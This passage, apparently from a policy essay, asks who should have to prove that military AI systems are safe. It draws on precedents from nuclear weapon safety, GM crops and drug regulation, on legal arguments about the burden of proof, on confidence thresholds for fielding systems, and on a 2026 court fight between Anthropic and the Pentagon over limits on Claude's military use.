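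The rules also gave researchers a reason to find out how dangerous the work was. In one set of experiments, they put the DNA of a mouse virus into bacteria and exposed mice to the bacteria, and the mice hardly ever became infected. The institutes began relaxing the rules in 1978 and had exempted most experiments by the early 1980s. Nobody can say whether the precautions prevented any harm, since the feared danger turned out to be small or absent. They delayed some research by a few years, which is a fairly small loss if they were unnecessary.

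Asilomar is a weaker precedent for weapons. The organisers left biological warfare off the agenda, and the scientists who observed the pause worked openly and depended on journals and public grants. The voluntary pause did not restrain the Soviet Union, which around the same time was setting up a large secret programme to engineer more dangerous germs, in breach of a treaty it had just signed.

Europe and the United States later disagreed about genetically modified crops, although they had much the same evidence. American officials decided in 1986 to regulate the products of genetic engineering under existing laws, and from 1992 the FDA treated most modified foods like other foods. Developers were responsible for safety and usually consulted the agency voluntarily. In the European Union, a company must obtain approval for each crop. It has to convince scientific assessors that the crop is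 safe, and the member governments then vote on it. The governments approved no new crops between 1998 and 2004, and a World Trade Organization panel ruled in 2006 that this had caused undue delay.

In 2016 the US National Academies reviewed the research and found no evidence that the genetically modified foods on sale were riskier to eat than conventional ones. European governments continued to oppose crops that the EU's own assessors had judged safe. Some had legitimate reasons unrelated to safety, such as protecting organic farms or limiting the power of seed companies. But a company can't meet a burden of proof with safety data if the objection is to something else. The Asilomar rules were easier to satisfy because everyone knew which experiments would justify relaxing them.

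The harm done by European caution is hard to separate from harm with other causes. The economists Justus Wesseler and David Zilberman estimated in 2014 that delays to Golden Rice, a crop modified to prevent vitamin A deficiency, had led to the loss of 1.4 million years of life in India over a decade. They blamed the crop's opponents, but breeders had also struggled to produce a variety that grew well.

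### Nuclear weapons during an arms race

American nuclear weapons must meet numerical limits as strict as those for airliners. The Department of Energy's *Nuclear Explosive and Weapon Surety Program* (2026) sets the current limits. Before a weapon receives the signals that enable it, the probability of a nuclear detonation must not exceed one in a billion over its life in normal conditions, or one in a million in any accident. If its chemical explosives go off at a single point, as they might in a crash, the probability of a nuclear yield above the equivalent of four pounds of TNT must also not exceed one in a million.

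Weaver's *One in a Million, Given the Accident* traces the limits to the Cold War. Crews originally kept a bomb's nuclear core separate until shortly before use, so a crash could not cause a nuclear explosion. In the late 1950s designers began sealing the core inside the bomb, which made weapons quicker to use but left switches as the main protection. In January 1961 a B-52 broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina, and dropped two hydrogen bombs. On one, the break-up and fall damaged or activated three of the four safety mechanisms, and a single low-voltage switch prevented a nuclear explosion. Crashes in Spain in 1966 and Greenland in January 1968 scattered radioactive material.

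The military had already tried to decide what risk was acceptable. One study assumed that the public would tolerate accidental nuclear explosions about as often as major natural disasters. It proposed limiting the yearly chance of an accidental explosion to one in 100,000 for hydrogen bombs and one in 125 for atomic bombs. Other agencies' figures could not be compared, because some gave the chance that an accident would cause an explosion, while others multiplied this by the chance of the accident. With the second method, a weapon that would explode in one out of 1,000 accidents could pass as "one in a million" if only one weapon in 1,000 had an accident.

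Carl Walske, a senior Pentagon official, set the limits in a letter of March 1968, less than eight weeks after the crash in Greenland. The chance of an unintended nuclear detonation could be no more than one in a billion over each weapon's lifetime and one in a million in each accident. *The Enhanced Nuclear Detonation Safety Theme* (Wolfgang, 2012) reprints his wording. The present limits are essentially the same.

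Engineers then had to find a way to show that a weapon met the safety requirements. Accident records were too limited for this. The United States has had 32 nuclear weapon accidents without a nuclear explosion, but even if all 32 had been fair tests, which they were not, we could conclude only that the chance of a nuclear explosion per accident was below about 9 per cent. Engineers at Sandia, one of the weapons laboratories, began testing components by burning and crushing them. Circuit boards melted and formed new connections, and switches closed by themselves. The engineers filled a room with charred circuit boards to convince visiting officials that the existing protection was unreliable.

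The weapon's designers stopped relying on predictions about each accident. They put the parts that cause detonation behind a barrier that keeps out stray electricity. Arming signals can pass only through switches called strong links, which let them through in response to a complex pattern that lightning or a short circuit is extremely unlikely to imitate. A fire might eventually destroy the barrier and the strong links, so the designers also included a weak link, a part that the weapon needs in order to detonate and that fails at a much lower temperature. The weapon is therefore disabled before the strong links fail, much as, in Wolfgang's comparison, an ice cream bar in a fire melts before a steel padlock softens.

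Testers could never try enough switches to show that one fails less than once in a million times, but they can reach that figure by combining barriers. About 3,000 trials without a failure would show that a switch fails less than once in 1,000 times. If two such switches fail independently, the chance that both fail is less than one in a million. Weaver concedes, however, that independence gets harder to achieve as a weapon becomes more complex.

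### Does rivalry rule out strict proof?

Walske wrote his letter while the Soviet Union was rapidly building up its missile force. In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, Khlaaf and West (2025) of the AI Now Institute, which is critical of the AI industry, note that American engineers, including the nuclear engineer Chauncey Starr, also developed their methods for judging acceptable risk during an arms race. They conclude that a race with China is no excuse for abandoning limits on acceptable risk for military AI.

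The nuclear case shows that a state can impose strict limits on its own weapons while a rival is arming, but that it may be slow to meet them. When Sandia's engineers proposed an extra safety switch for missile warheads in the late 1950s, the Army objected that it would make the weapons less reliable. In the 1970s, almost every weapon in the stockpile needed changes to fully meet the new safety design, but the Pentagon and the laboratories were reluctant to pay for them. By 1990 only half the stockpile had the new design. The older weapons stayed in service, so for about two decades designers had to prove that new weapons were safe, while anyone worried about an old weapon had to prove that it was dangerous enough to be worth fixing.

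Khlaaf and West also say that Americans set their safety limits largely through democratic deliberation. The nuclear limits are a poor example, since an official set them in a letter. At the time, military spokesmen were telling the public that an accidental nuclear explosion was practically impossible.

Safety also conflicted less with military rivalry for nuclear weapons than it may for AI. A bomb spends nearly all its time in storage or on alert, and its safety features protect people then without making it less destructive in war. But a more cautious targeting system will sometimes hold fire on a real tank. The likely victims differ too. An accident with an American bomb would probably have killed Americans or allies, so the government had a strong reason of its own to prevent one.

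The Los Alamos Study Group's *Nuclear Weapons Safety*, written by disarmament campaigners, argues that the government went too far with safety upgrades to nuclear weapons because they bought far less safety per dollar than other federal programmes. The paper may have been right if expected deaths were all that mattered, since no accident had caused a nuclear explosion. But calculating expected deaths requires the probability of such an explosion, which no one could determine from the accident record.

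Engineers can show that a nuclear weapon meets its safety limits mainly because a bomb is safe when it does nothing. They know which parts must receive energy for it to explode, so they can block the path and make sure that damage leaves the bomb unable to detonate. An autonomous weapon in use has to attack some things and spare others. Its image recogniser has no physical barrier between "tank" and "bus", and no part that fails and disables the weapon when the software is about to confuse them.

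Adding a second recogniser is much less effective than adding a second switch. Suppose two models each mistake a bus for a tank one time in 1,000. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong one time in a million. If the second model makes the same mistake in one out of ten cases where the first is wrong, both are wrong one time in 10,000, which is 100 times as often. The errors of models trained on similar pictures could easily overlap more than that.

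However, the nuclear method does work for the parts of an AI weapon that can be simple, such as a timer, a fuse that stays locked until the drone has left its own side's territory, or a switch that only a person can close. These devices don't have to recognise anything. Engineers could test two of them separately, multiply their failure probabilities, and make strong claims that a drone will not explode in its hangar or fly for more than an hour. They still couldn't say how often it would mistake a bus for a tank. The same approach suits nuclear command, where the surest protection against a mistaken launch by software is to not connect the software to anything that can launch.

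### Which features carry over to military AI?

| Field | Who must show what | Standard | What led to the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicines (US) | The company shows the regulator that a drug is safe and works | Well-controlled trials, traditionally two | Thalidomide |
| Airliners (US) | The maker shows the regulator that the design is safe | About one in a billion per flight hour for catastrophic failures, and none from a single fault | Concorde and increasingly complex aircraft |
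| Chemicals (EU) | The maker or importer supplies data on hazards | A set of tests that grows with the quantity | Lack of data on older chemicals |
| Modified crops (EU) | The company convinces assessors and member governments | Case by case, with no number | Worry about unknown effects |
| Nuclear weapons (US) | The weapons laboratories show that a design will not detonate by accident | One in a million per accident and one in a billion per lifetime | A series of bomber crashes |

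These systems depend on conditions that military AI often lacks. The ratings below are rough, and "partly" covers a wide range.

| Condition | Medicines | Airliners | Chemicals | Modified crops | Nuclear weapons | Military AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable product | Yes | Mostly | Yes | Mostly | Yes | Only if frozen |
| Defined use | Mostly | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes | Sometimes |
| Independent regulator | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes | Partly | Rarely |
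| Published failures | Yes | Yes | Partly | Partly | Late | Rarely |
| Victims who can sue | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | Hardly ever |
| No adversary | Yes | Mostly | Yes | Yes | No | No |

A ministry can create the first two conditions if it accepts the drawbacks. A pill in a pharmacy is the same as the pill in the trial, and an aircraft maker that modifies a certified plane must at least assess how the change affects the safety analysis. A ministry could likewise freeze each approved version of an AI system, but it would then give up the rapid updates that Hegseth wants. It could also approve a system for one job, as the FDA approves a drug for a particular illness. This is realistic for a weapon that attacks warships at sea, but much harder for a language model that officers use for everything from supply lists to campaign plans. Commanders would be tempted to stretch the model's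 approved use, as doctors do when they prescribe a drug for an illness it isn't approved for.

Independent judgement is possible even when the evidence is secret. The Department of Defense's *Nuclear Surety* describes how the Pentagon and the Department of Energy share responsibility for the safety of nuclear weapons. Both are part of the same government and have an interest in the weapons working, so neither is as independent as a drug regulator. But the laboratories that design the weapons answer to a different department from the armed forces that use them, and people in both departments are cleared to see the evidence. Most military AI has no second department that shares responsibility for its safety.

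Secrecy does more damage to learning from failures. Sandia's engineers could study the accident reports and made the weapons safer as a result, but the public could not see the reports, and the engineers often waited years for the money to make changes they considered urgent. A Sandia engineer's 1969 memo about the narrow escape at Goldsboro became public only in 2013. If records of AI errors stay inside the armed forces, they could still help the people who build the systems, provided those people get to see them, but outsiders would have little evidence to show a parliament when asking it to pay for repairs.

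The threat of legal action gives companies a reason to look for faults before they sell a product. In 2021 Boeing agreed to pay $500 million to the families of those killed in the 737 MAX crashes, as part of a $2.5 billion settlement with the US government. But the family of someone killed by mistake in an American air strike abroad has almost no chance in court. The law that allows people to sue the US government for negligence excludes claims that arise in a foreign country and claims over combat in wartime. American courts also protect contractors that built equipment to the government's specifications. The burden of proof for a weapon therefore has to come from the government's own rules rather than from private lawsuits.

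The absence of an adversary is the hardest condition to replace, and the nuclear limits don't show how to do it. The Soviet Union put pressure on the United States to build weapons quickly, but it had little influence on whether a bomb would explode in a plane crash. An enemy who paints a tank to look like a bus changes the AI system's failure rate. Both sets of rules with a one-in-a-billion limit leave deliberate interference out of the calculation. The FAA's definition of external events, such as storms and bird strikes, excludes sabotage. The published nuclear limits cover detonation before the enabling signals arrive, and the Department of Energy puts its detailed requirements on deliberate unauthorised use in a classified annex. The Department of Defense's *DoDI 3150.02* (2024) requires officials to prevent unauthorised actions "by physical or digital means", but doesn't attach a probability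 to that requirement.

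## Who should have to show that a military AI system is safe?

Any of several parties could carry all or part of the burden of proving that a military AI system is safe. One company may train the model and another build it into a weapon. A ministry buys and tests the result, and a commander decides when to use it. Independent examiners could check their work, and outsiders may object to the system. By contrast, a drug company designs its product, runs the trials and keeps the profits, so a regulator knows whom to ask for evidence.

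People usually give four reasons for placing the burden of proof on one party: it has the information, it controls the risk, it benefits from the activity, or the mistake it is likely to make is worse than the other side's.

| Party | Knows | Controls | Gains from fielding | Likelier mistake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | How it trained the model, and known faults | Design and new versions | Revenue | Fielding an unsafe system |
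| Ministry | Trial results, planned uses, accident records | Whether, where and with what limits to field | Military advantage | Fielding an unsafe system |
| Commander | The target and its surroundings | Each use | Safer soldiers, faster attacks | Using an unsafe system |
| Independent examiner | Whatever the others hand over | Approval, if the law gives it that power | Nothing | Withholding a safe system |
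| Objectors | Public reports | Almost nothing | Usually nothing | Opposing a safe system |

There is a good case for placing the burden of proof on the developer and the ministry, because they know the most about the system, have the most control over it and benefit from its use. Commanders also benefit, but they usually receive the system after others have tested it and can't repeat the tests. An examiner has no evidence of its own, so it is better suited to judging the case for safety than to making it. Whether it is worse to field an unsafe system or to reject a safe one depends on the system.

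### Judge Weeramantry's dissent

The best-known legal argument for placing the burden of proof on whoever has the information comes from a case about nuclear tests. In 1995 France was about to resume testing, this time under two Pacific atolls, and New Zealand asked the International Court of Justice to reopen a case it had brought over earlier French tests. According to the court's summary, the judges refused by 12 votes to 3 because their 1974 judgment had concerned atmospheric tests.

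In his dissent (International Court of Justice, 1995), Judge Christopher Weeramantry observed that someone who complains of a threat to the environment may struggle to prove it because the necessary information is largely "in the hands of the party causing or threatening the damage". New Zealand told the court that France had allowed only three limited scientific visits to Mururoa atoll and none to Fangataufa atoll, where it had set off its larger bombs. Weeramantry saw the precautionary principle as the law's answer to this difficulty. He wrote that once the objector shows that a danger is reasonably possible, those who say the activity is safe must prove that it is.

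The opinion is weak legal authority because it is a dissent and Weeramantry did not rely on the reversal. He thought the rule was well enough established for the court to apply, but he left the burden on New Zealand and concluded that it had made out a preliminary case. When the same court considered the Uruguayan pulp mills 15 years later, it declined to reverse the burden of proof.

Weeramantry's reasoning is much stronger than its legal authority. He pointed out that France could have ended the dispute with an environmental assessment, because New Zealand would have lost if the assessment had confirmed that the tests were safe. France finished testing in January 1996. Two years later, an International Atomic Energy Agency study requested by France found that the radioactivity left at the atolls would cause no detectable harm to health. France may therefore have been right that the tests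 were safe, but its neighbours got this evidence only after the testing had ended.

A defence ministry is in much the same position as France was, though it has better reasons for secrecy. Weeramantry's argument requires the ministry to convince somebody other than itself. That could be an examiner with a security clearance, so publication isn't required.

### Splitting the burden between developer and ministry

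Druzin and colleagues extend Weeramantry's reasoning to AI companies, arguing that these companies should fully understand the threat their products pose before selling them. Companies probably should, but they don't fully understand the threat from learned systems. A company that sells a general-purpose model may not even know what an army does with it.

Court records from a dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon show that each side has different information about Anthropic's model, Claude. According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Anthropic can't see what military users ask Claude, and it can't alter or shut down a version once the Pentagon has installed it. The Pentagon and its contractors test each new version on prompts that mimic real tasks, without Anthropic's supervision. Anthropic therefore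 knows how it trained the model and where the model tends to fail, while the Pentagon knows what the model is for and how well it did in trials.

Neither the developer nor the ministry could make a complete case for safety alone. The developer should have to disclose the faults it knows about and the uses it has not tested. The ministry should have to show that the system is safe enough for a particular use. If the evidence is inconclusive, the decision should go against the ministry, because it chooses the use and can add limits. A commander should have to show only that the conditions of an attack match the ones the ministry approved. Objectors should have to give reasons for their concern, as under German environmental law, but should not have to prove it from records they can't see.

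This arrangement needs an examiner who can refuse approval. A ministry that only has to satisfy its own programme office is in the position Boeing was in when its own employees approved parts of its designs. But an examiner who gains nothing from a new weapon may be too slow to approve it, as critics say of drug regulators, so the standard of proof should vary by system.

### Who speaks for foreign civilians?

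For all four reasons, families living near a foreign army's target would be the worst people to ask for proof. They also can't vote in that army's country, so the minister who approves the system has little political reason to consider them.

When an army fights at the invitation of another state, that state could help protect its civilians by asking for the test results before it lets the system in. Civilians in an enemy country have no such protection, and their own government may add to the danger by parking launchers beside their homes.

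Weeramantry faced a similar problem with future generations, whom the French tests could harm because one by-product has a half-life of more than 20,000 years. He thought the court should act as their trustee, as a national court does for an infant "unable to speak for itself". Foreign civilians can speak, but the people who approve weapons don't have to listen to them, and no court acts as their trustee before an army fields a system.

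A ministry could appoint someone to argue for civilians. In the American court that approves secret surveillance, the people under surveillance can't appear because they don't know about it, so since 2015 judges have been able to appoint outsiders with security clearances to argue for privacy and civil liberties. An advocate for civilians could likewise read the trial results, ask why the engineers included no ambulances in the tests, and argue against approval before the examiner. She couldn't consult the people she represented, and a ministry that chose her might choose someone agreeable, but no one else in the process would have the job of noticing when the ministry had overlooked civilians.

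### Zając's division of the burden

The philosopher Maciek Zając divides the burden of proof according to the kind of argument each side makes. In *Burden of Proof in the Autonomous Weapons Debate* (2024), he notes that supporters and opponents of a ban on autonomous weapons have been deadlocked for years. He thinks it is legitimate to say in advance which side loses if the argument is inconclusive, because states will decide whether to build the weapons even if philosophers don't agree.

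Zając puts the burden of proving compliance with the law of war on the people who oppose a general ban. He argues that each model must pass tests that realistically reproduce where and how it is meant to be used, and that no army should deploy a model that fails. He suspects that many designs with learned software will fail, and possibly all of them for a time. Manufacturers and armed forces may then press for easier tests, and resisting that pressure may be the most important task for ethicists who work on these weapons.

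This burden is very easy to meet if a ban advocate claims that no autonomous weapon could ever obey the law, because a single counterexample refutes the claim. Zając's example is an uncrewed fighter that attacks aircraft only inside a combat zone closed to civil traffic. Everyone aboard an enemy aircraft there is a combatant, and in modern long-range air combat a crew can surrender only by bailing out. Zając sees no reason to expect the fighter to break the law as long as it stays in the zone.

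The example is slightly too simple, because airliners sometimes enter closed airspace. In 1983 a Soviet fighter pilot shot down a South Korean airliner that had strayed into prohibited airspace, killing all 269 people on board. But Zając only has to show that some autonomous weapon could comply, and an autonomous fighter that checked for airliners before firing plausibly could.

On every other objection, Zając puts the burden of proof on the people who want a ban. The law of war already balances military need against humanity, but nobody has yet weighed other objections against the needs of defence. Governments have a duty to protect their citizens, and people can't enjoy their human rights under a state that can't defend itself. Asking Ukraine, Taiwan or South Korea to give up a powerful new weapon means asking their people to accept a serious risk. Zając therefore wants critics to give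 reasons that are about as weighty and widely accepted as national defence, and that they would also apply to other weapons. He rejects the question of whether soldiers can use a robot honourably, because people don't ask it about other weapons.

Zając then finds that ban advocates have not met this burden. They warn that autonomous weapons could make wars more frequent, upset the nuclear balance, or help terrorists and dictators. He takes these dangers seriously but doubts that a general ban is the remedy because, for example, only some of the weapons threaten nuclear forces, and terrorists already ignore the law. He is more dismissive of the argument that a machine violates the dignity of the soldiers it kills. If an attack obeys the law of war, he thinks critics still have to name the duty it breaches.

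The weakest part of Zając's division is the military advantage. He calls the value of autonomous weapons "somewhat speculative" and then assumes, for the sake of the article, that it is at least comparable to the value of drones. He argues that the debate would otherwise be pointless, and indeed few people would campaign against a useless weapon. But the burden he places on ban advocates is heavy only because the assumed advantage is large. Armed forces have most of the evidence about that advantage, so by Weeramantry's reasoning they should have to supply it. In *Balancing the lopsided debate on autonomous weapon systems*, Jevglevskaja and Liivoja complain that the United Nations experts paid limited attention to the possible benefits of autonomy. States that want those benefits to count could start by publishing evidence of them.

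A state can also avoid Zając's burden by choosing a convenient definition. *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) criticises a British definition, used until recently, which was so strict that the government could say it had no autonomous weapons and no plans for any. Under such a definition, the government has no autonomous weapons to prove safe. Critics can also make nearly every autonomous weapon look impossible to test by defining autonomy to include learning on the battlefield.

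### What ban advocates can reply

Ban advocates can answer that Zając examines one weapon at a time, while they mainly fear what happens when everybody has them. Early campaigning encouraged his approach. Human Rights Watch, which wants a pre-emptive ban, gave the example of a robot that attacks children because they are playing with toy guns, a mistake that better software might prevent. In Issues in Science and Technology's *Banning Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, the computer scientist Stuart Russell calls this focus on accidental targeting a "strategic mistake". He worries more that a few people could one day launch huge numbers of cheap drones, each picking its own victim. *We should not dismiss the dangers of killer robots so quickly*, written by a supporter of a ban for The Conversation, likewise says that the main argument is about where an AI arms race would end.

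Testing each model does nothing about the danger of an arms race. A drone that passes every test is more useful to an army, so rivals have more reason to copy it. No one can produce firm evidence of a disastrous arms race before it happens, and the precautionary principle tells governments not to wait for such evidence. States can also correct a mistaken ban more easily than a mistaken decision to allow the weapons. They can lift a ban after losing some years of military benefit, but they can't collect the drones from every army and militia that has bought them.

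This is a good reply for small drones that hunt people, which are cheap and easy to copy, but a much weaker one for uncrewed fighters or guns that defend ships against missiles, which few militias could afford. Zając's point about terrorists doesn't defeat the reply, because a treaty can make a weapon rarer and harder to buy even if it doesn't persuade any terrorists. The harder problem is that a ban binds only the states that join, so Ukraine would give up weapons that Russia kept.

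Zając, who proposed his own rules in *Beyond Deadlock* (2022), concedes that narrower criticisms are more powerful than a general case against autonomy. One narrower proposal, from the Red Cross, would ban autonomous weapons that target people but allow some that attack tanks and warships. Its supporters have to explain why one class of weapon is especially dangerous, but they don't have to show that using a robot fighter over an empty sea is wrong.

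### Making states and manufacturers pay

Ministries and companies would have more reason to look for faults if they had to pay for the damage. *Teaching AI, Ethics, Law and Policy* (2019) quotes a list of parties that might be held responsible for an autonomous weapon's unlawful attacks: states, commanders, manufacturers and programmers. But victims have limited recourse against them. Prosecutors usually have to show that a person intended a war crime or was at least reckless. American law largely shields contractors who built what the government ordered. A state owes compensation if its forces break the law of war, but an honest mistake that kills civilians may not break it.

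One proposal would fill the gap with three principles from environmental law:

- Under the principle of prevention, a state must take reasonable steps against harm it can foresee. It would have to test a weapon, monitor it and withdraw it if it kept making mistakes, and the manufacturer would have to report the faults it knew about.
- Precaution would extend these duties to serious dangers that the evidence has not yet confirmed, such as errors in a city unlike any in the trials.
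- Under the polluter-pays principle, whoever creates a danger bears the cost of the damage. The state would compensate victims even if nobody was at fault, and could recover part of the money from a manufacturer that had hidden a fault.

In 2016, the law professor Rebecca Crootof argued that states should pay for "war torts", meaning serious violations of the law of war by autonomous weapons, even when no individual acted wilfully. States have accepted liability without fault before. Under a 1972 convention, a state that launches a satellite must pay for any damage the satellite does on the ground. After a Soviet satellite with a nuclear reactor broke up over northern Canada in 1978, the Soviet Union paid Canada 3 million Canadian dollars.

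The ministry's financial incentive to run more trials depends on the size of the payments. Suppose extra trials cost $10 million and would prevent two wrongful deaths on average. After an American gunship attacked a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, in 2015, the United States paid $6,000 to the family of each person killed. At that rate, the trials would save the ministry $12,000 in payments. The US Department of Transportation values a life at about $13 million when it decides whether a safety measure is worth its cost. If the ministry had to pay that much for each death, the trials would save it about $26 million in payments.

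Victims' families would also need a way to prove how their relatives died, but they can't show that a recognition error caused a strike if the army keeps the drone's records secret. Weeramantry's reasoning suggests that once a family shows that an autonomous weapon probably carried out the attack, the state should have to pay unless it produces records that prove otherwise. The state would therefore also have to pay if the drone had kept no records.

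None of this replaces proof that a system is safe before it is fielded. A state at war might pay to keep using a dangerous weapon, and compensation can't undo an accidental war.

### How confident should a ministry be?

The formula for weighing the two mistakes also gives a standard of proof. A ministry should field a system only if the probability that it is safe exceeds *U*/(*U* + *W*), where *U* is the extra loss from fielding an unsafe system and *W* is the loss from withholding a safe one.

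In the first air-defence example, fielding an unreliable system leads to 330 more deaths than holding it back, and withholding a reliable one leads to 60 more than fielding it. The threshold is therefore 330/390, or about 85 per cent. At the base under missile attack, fielding an unreliable system adds only 100 deaths and withholding a reliable one adds 290, so the threshold falls to 26 per cent. The army should then field the system even if it is probably unsafe, as long as the chance that it is reliable is above 26 per cent.

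These figures assume that the army must either field the system without limits or not at all. If it can restrict the system to airspace closed to civil aircraft, then in the first example it needs to be 40 per cent confident that the software is reliable to field the restricted version, and 91 per cent confident to lift the restriction. At the base under attack, the restricted version saves lives whether or not the software is reliable, so the army can field it at once, but lifting the restriction still requires 91 per cent confidence. An emergency can therefore justify using a system early without justifying its unrestricted use.

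The threshold also helps determine who should lose when the evidence is inconclusive. Suppose inconclusive trials leave people about 50 per cent confident that a system is safe. If the threshold is above 50 per cent, the system stays out of service, so the ministry carries the burden of proof. If it is lower, the ministry can go ahead unless an objector produces evidence of danger. The table applies this to different uses. The ratios are guesses, except in the two air-defence examples. Every row assumes that the ministry can't impose limits.

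| Use | *U* to *W* | Confidence needed | Who carries the burden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Air defence at a base under attack | 100 to 290 | 26% | Objectors |
| Forecasting spare parts | 1 to 2 | 33% | Objectors |
| Air defence in the first example | 330 to 60 | 85% | Ministry |
| Recommending targets in a city | 20 to 1 | 95% | Ministry |
| Attacking people in a city without a human decision | 50 to 1 | 98% | Ministry |
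| Launching nuclear weapons without a human decision | 1 million to 1 | 99.9999% | Ministry |

Nobody could honestly be 99.9999 per cent confident about how learned software would behave in a nuclear crisis, so in practice this burden of proof is a ban. For AI that manages spare parts, the buyer's ordinary checks are enough. Debate will probably be most useful for the systems in the middle of the table, where better evidence could change the decision.

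A ministry could lower its threshold by undercounting some victims. Suppose 300 of the 330 extra deaths in the first example would be foreign airline passengers. If the ministry gave each of them a tenth of a citizen's weight, *U* would drop from 330 to 60 and the threshold from 85 to 50 per cent, without any new trials. The office that wants the system therefore shouldn't set the ratio. A parliament could set it in public for each class of use, because publishing the ratio wouldn't reveal a particular weapon's faults to an enemy.

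### Anthropic's two limits

In 2026 the Pentagon and Anthropic fought over whether a developer may forbid a military use that it considers unsafe. American defence and intelligence agencies had been using Claude since 2024, under terms that ruled out lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses". The company dropped most of its restrictions but kept those two. According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told officials that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably, and that the proposed limits came from the company's knowledge of its models' "capabilities, edge cases, and failure modes".

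When Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February 2026, Hegseth called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" but said that the department could choose from many other vendors that had never raised them. He gave the company three days to accept, and it refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth announced that he was designating the company a supply-chain risk, and barred military contractors from doing business with it.

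The Pentagon has a serious argument that an elected government, unlike a company, is answerable for military operations. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, writes of the "operational uncertainty" that arises when a supplier keeps control over lawful uses of a critical system. Under Secretary Emil Michael, who negotiated for the department, said Anthropic had told officials they would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of its limits. Such a call would be useless against missiles that arrive in minutes. A developer can also be too cautious, and soldiers would suffer the consequences.

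Anthropic's position is that it knew more than its customer about where Claude fails. It said it had never objected to particular military operations, and it offered to help the department move to another supplier. The limits existed only in the contract, since the company had no technical way to enforce them.

On 27 August Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. She found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its speech and had denied it a fair process. She held that the law behind the designation was meant for sabotage by an adversary, and that stubbornness over contract terms was not sabotage. Government lawyers had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. Lin added that the department was free to choose its AI vendor.

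A month later, on 25 September, the federal appeals court in Washington upheld a parallel designation under a 2018 procurement law, which Anthropic had also challenged. The vote was two to one. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), the court held that the department had "ample support" for treating the continued use of Claude as a national-security risk. Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* reports that the majority considered it the Secretary's job to balance the risks from new technology.

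Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case. In its petition, the company says that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted on 20 November that the full court would probably agree, because it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

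The two courts disagreed mainly about how much the government had to prove before it could exclude a supplier, and neither had to decide whether Claude was safe enough to control weapons. Lin looked for evidence that Anthropic might sabotage its own model and found none. The appeals court majority deferred to the Secretary. At the hearing in May, both of its judges had emphasised the model's unpredictability. According to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*, Judge Katsas said that Claude "might not work in ways the government wants it to work", and Judge Rao called it "a fundamental black box". Anthropic had given much the same reason for keeping Claude out of autonomous weapons. If doubt about a model's behaviour is enough to exclude its maker, it should also count against letting any similar model choose whom to kill.

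A vendor that raises no concerns may have a better model, or it may not have looked for faults. If a company can lose its military business by reporting its model's limits and keep that business by staying silent, it has a reason not to look. A ministry could remove that reason by requiring every vendor to state in writing which uses it has tested and which it considers unsafe.

The developer would not need a veto, because a ministry could exceed a stated limit only after using its own trials to show an independent examiner that the system was safe enough for the intended use. The ministry would have to do this before deployment, so that no officer would have to call the company during an attack. Anthropic could still decline to sell and the department could buy elsewhere, but the department would have to produce the same kind of evidence for the replacement.

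## What evidence would be enough, and do defence ministries ask for it?

Before a ministry can collect evidence that a system is safe enough, somebody has to decide how much risk is acceptable. Engineers call this limit a risk threshold. The standard of proof is how confident the ministry must be that the system stays within the limit. If a ministry wants 95 per cent confidence that a weapon hits the wrong target less than once in 1,000 uses, the risk threshold is once in 1,000 and the standard of proof is 95 per cent.

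### How safe is safe enough?

The nuclear engineer Chauncey Starr tried to judge how much risk is acceptable by looking at the risks people already accepted. In 1969 he estimated that, for a similar benefit, Americans accepted about 1,000 times as much risk from activities they chose, such as skiing, as from those imposed on them. According to Khlaaf and West, he later proposed an upper limit for nuclear power of about one death a year for every 10,000 people, which he considered a normal everyday risk. His design target was far lower, at about a hundredth of the minimal risk from natural hazards.

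Starr thought engineers should measure a risk and society should decide whether to accept it. Khlaaf and West apply this to military AI. They want legislatures, courts and civil society to agree on limits, and they complain that AI companies have been choosing the limits because nobody else has.

Engineers can turn a public limit of this kind into an error rate they can test. Suppose an army uses targeting software 2,000 times a year in a city of 500,000 people, and each mistaken strike kills five civilians. A limit of one death per 10,000 people a year allows 50 deaths, which is ten mistakes, or one in every 200 uses. A limit of one per million allows one death every two years, or one mistake in 20,000 uses. Showing with 95 per cent confidence that the software meets the looser limit takes about 600 trials without a mistake, and the stricter limit takes about 60,000.

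An average over the whole city can hide a much higher risk in one area. If all 50 deaths were among the 5,000 people who live around a barracks, their risk would be one in 100. Safety engineers therefore limit individual risk, which is one person's yearly chance of being killed, to protect people such as those near the barracks. They set a separate limit on societal risk, which is the chance of an event that kills many people at once, such as the shooting down of an airliner.

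A well-known weakness of Starr's method is that people may put up with a danger because they have no choice. In the 1970s, Americans told psychologists that they wanted many common technologies to be safer. The method works even less well for civilians near a foreign army's targets, who get none of the benefit and have not accepted the risk.

British law adds a test that doesn't depend on a fixed number. In 1949 the Court of Appeal considered the case of a miner who died when part of an unsupported underground road collapsed. The judges held that an employer may leave a risk in place only if the money, time and trouble needed to remove it would be grossly disproportionate to the risk. Engineers call this reducing risk to "as low as reasonably practicable". Since 1974 an employer accused of breaking this duty has had to prove that it could not reasonably have done more.

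Suppose a better camera for a weapon costs £6 million and would prevent two deaths, which the government values at £2 million each. The camera would fail an ordinary cost-benefit test, because its benefit is only £4 million. But if a cost is grossly disproportionate only when it exceeds three times the benefit, the ministry would have to buy the camera at any price up to £12 million. The law sets no such multiple, so officials have some room to argue about which costs are grossly disproportionate.

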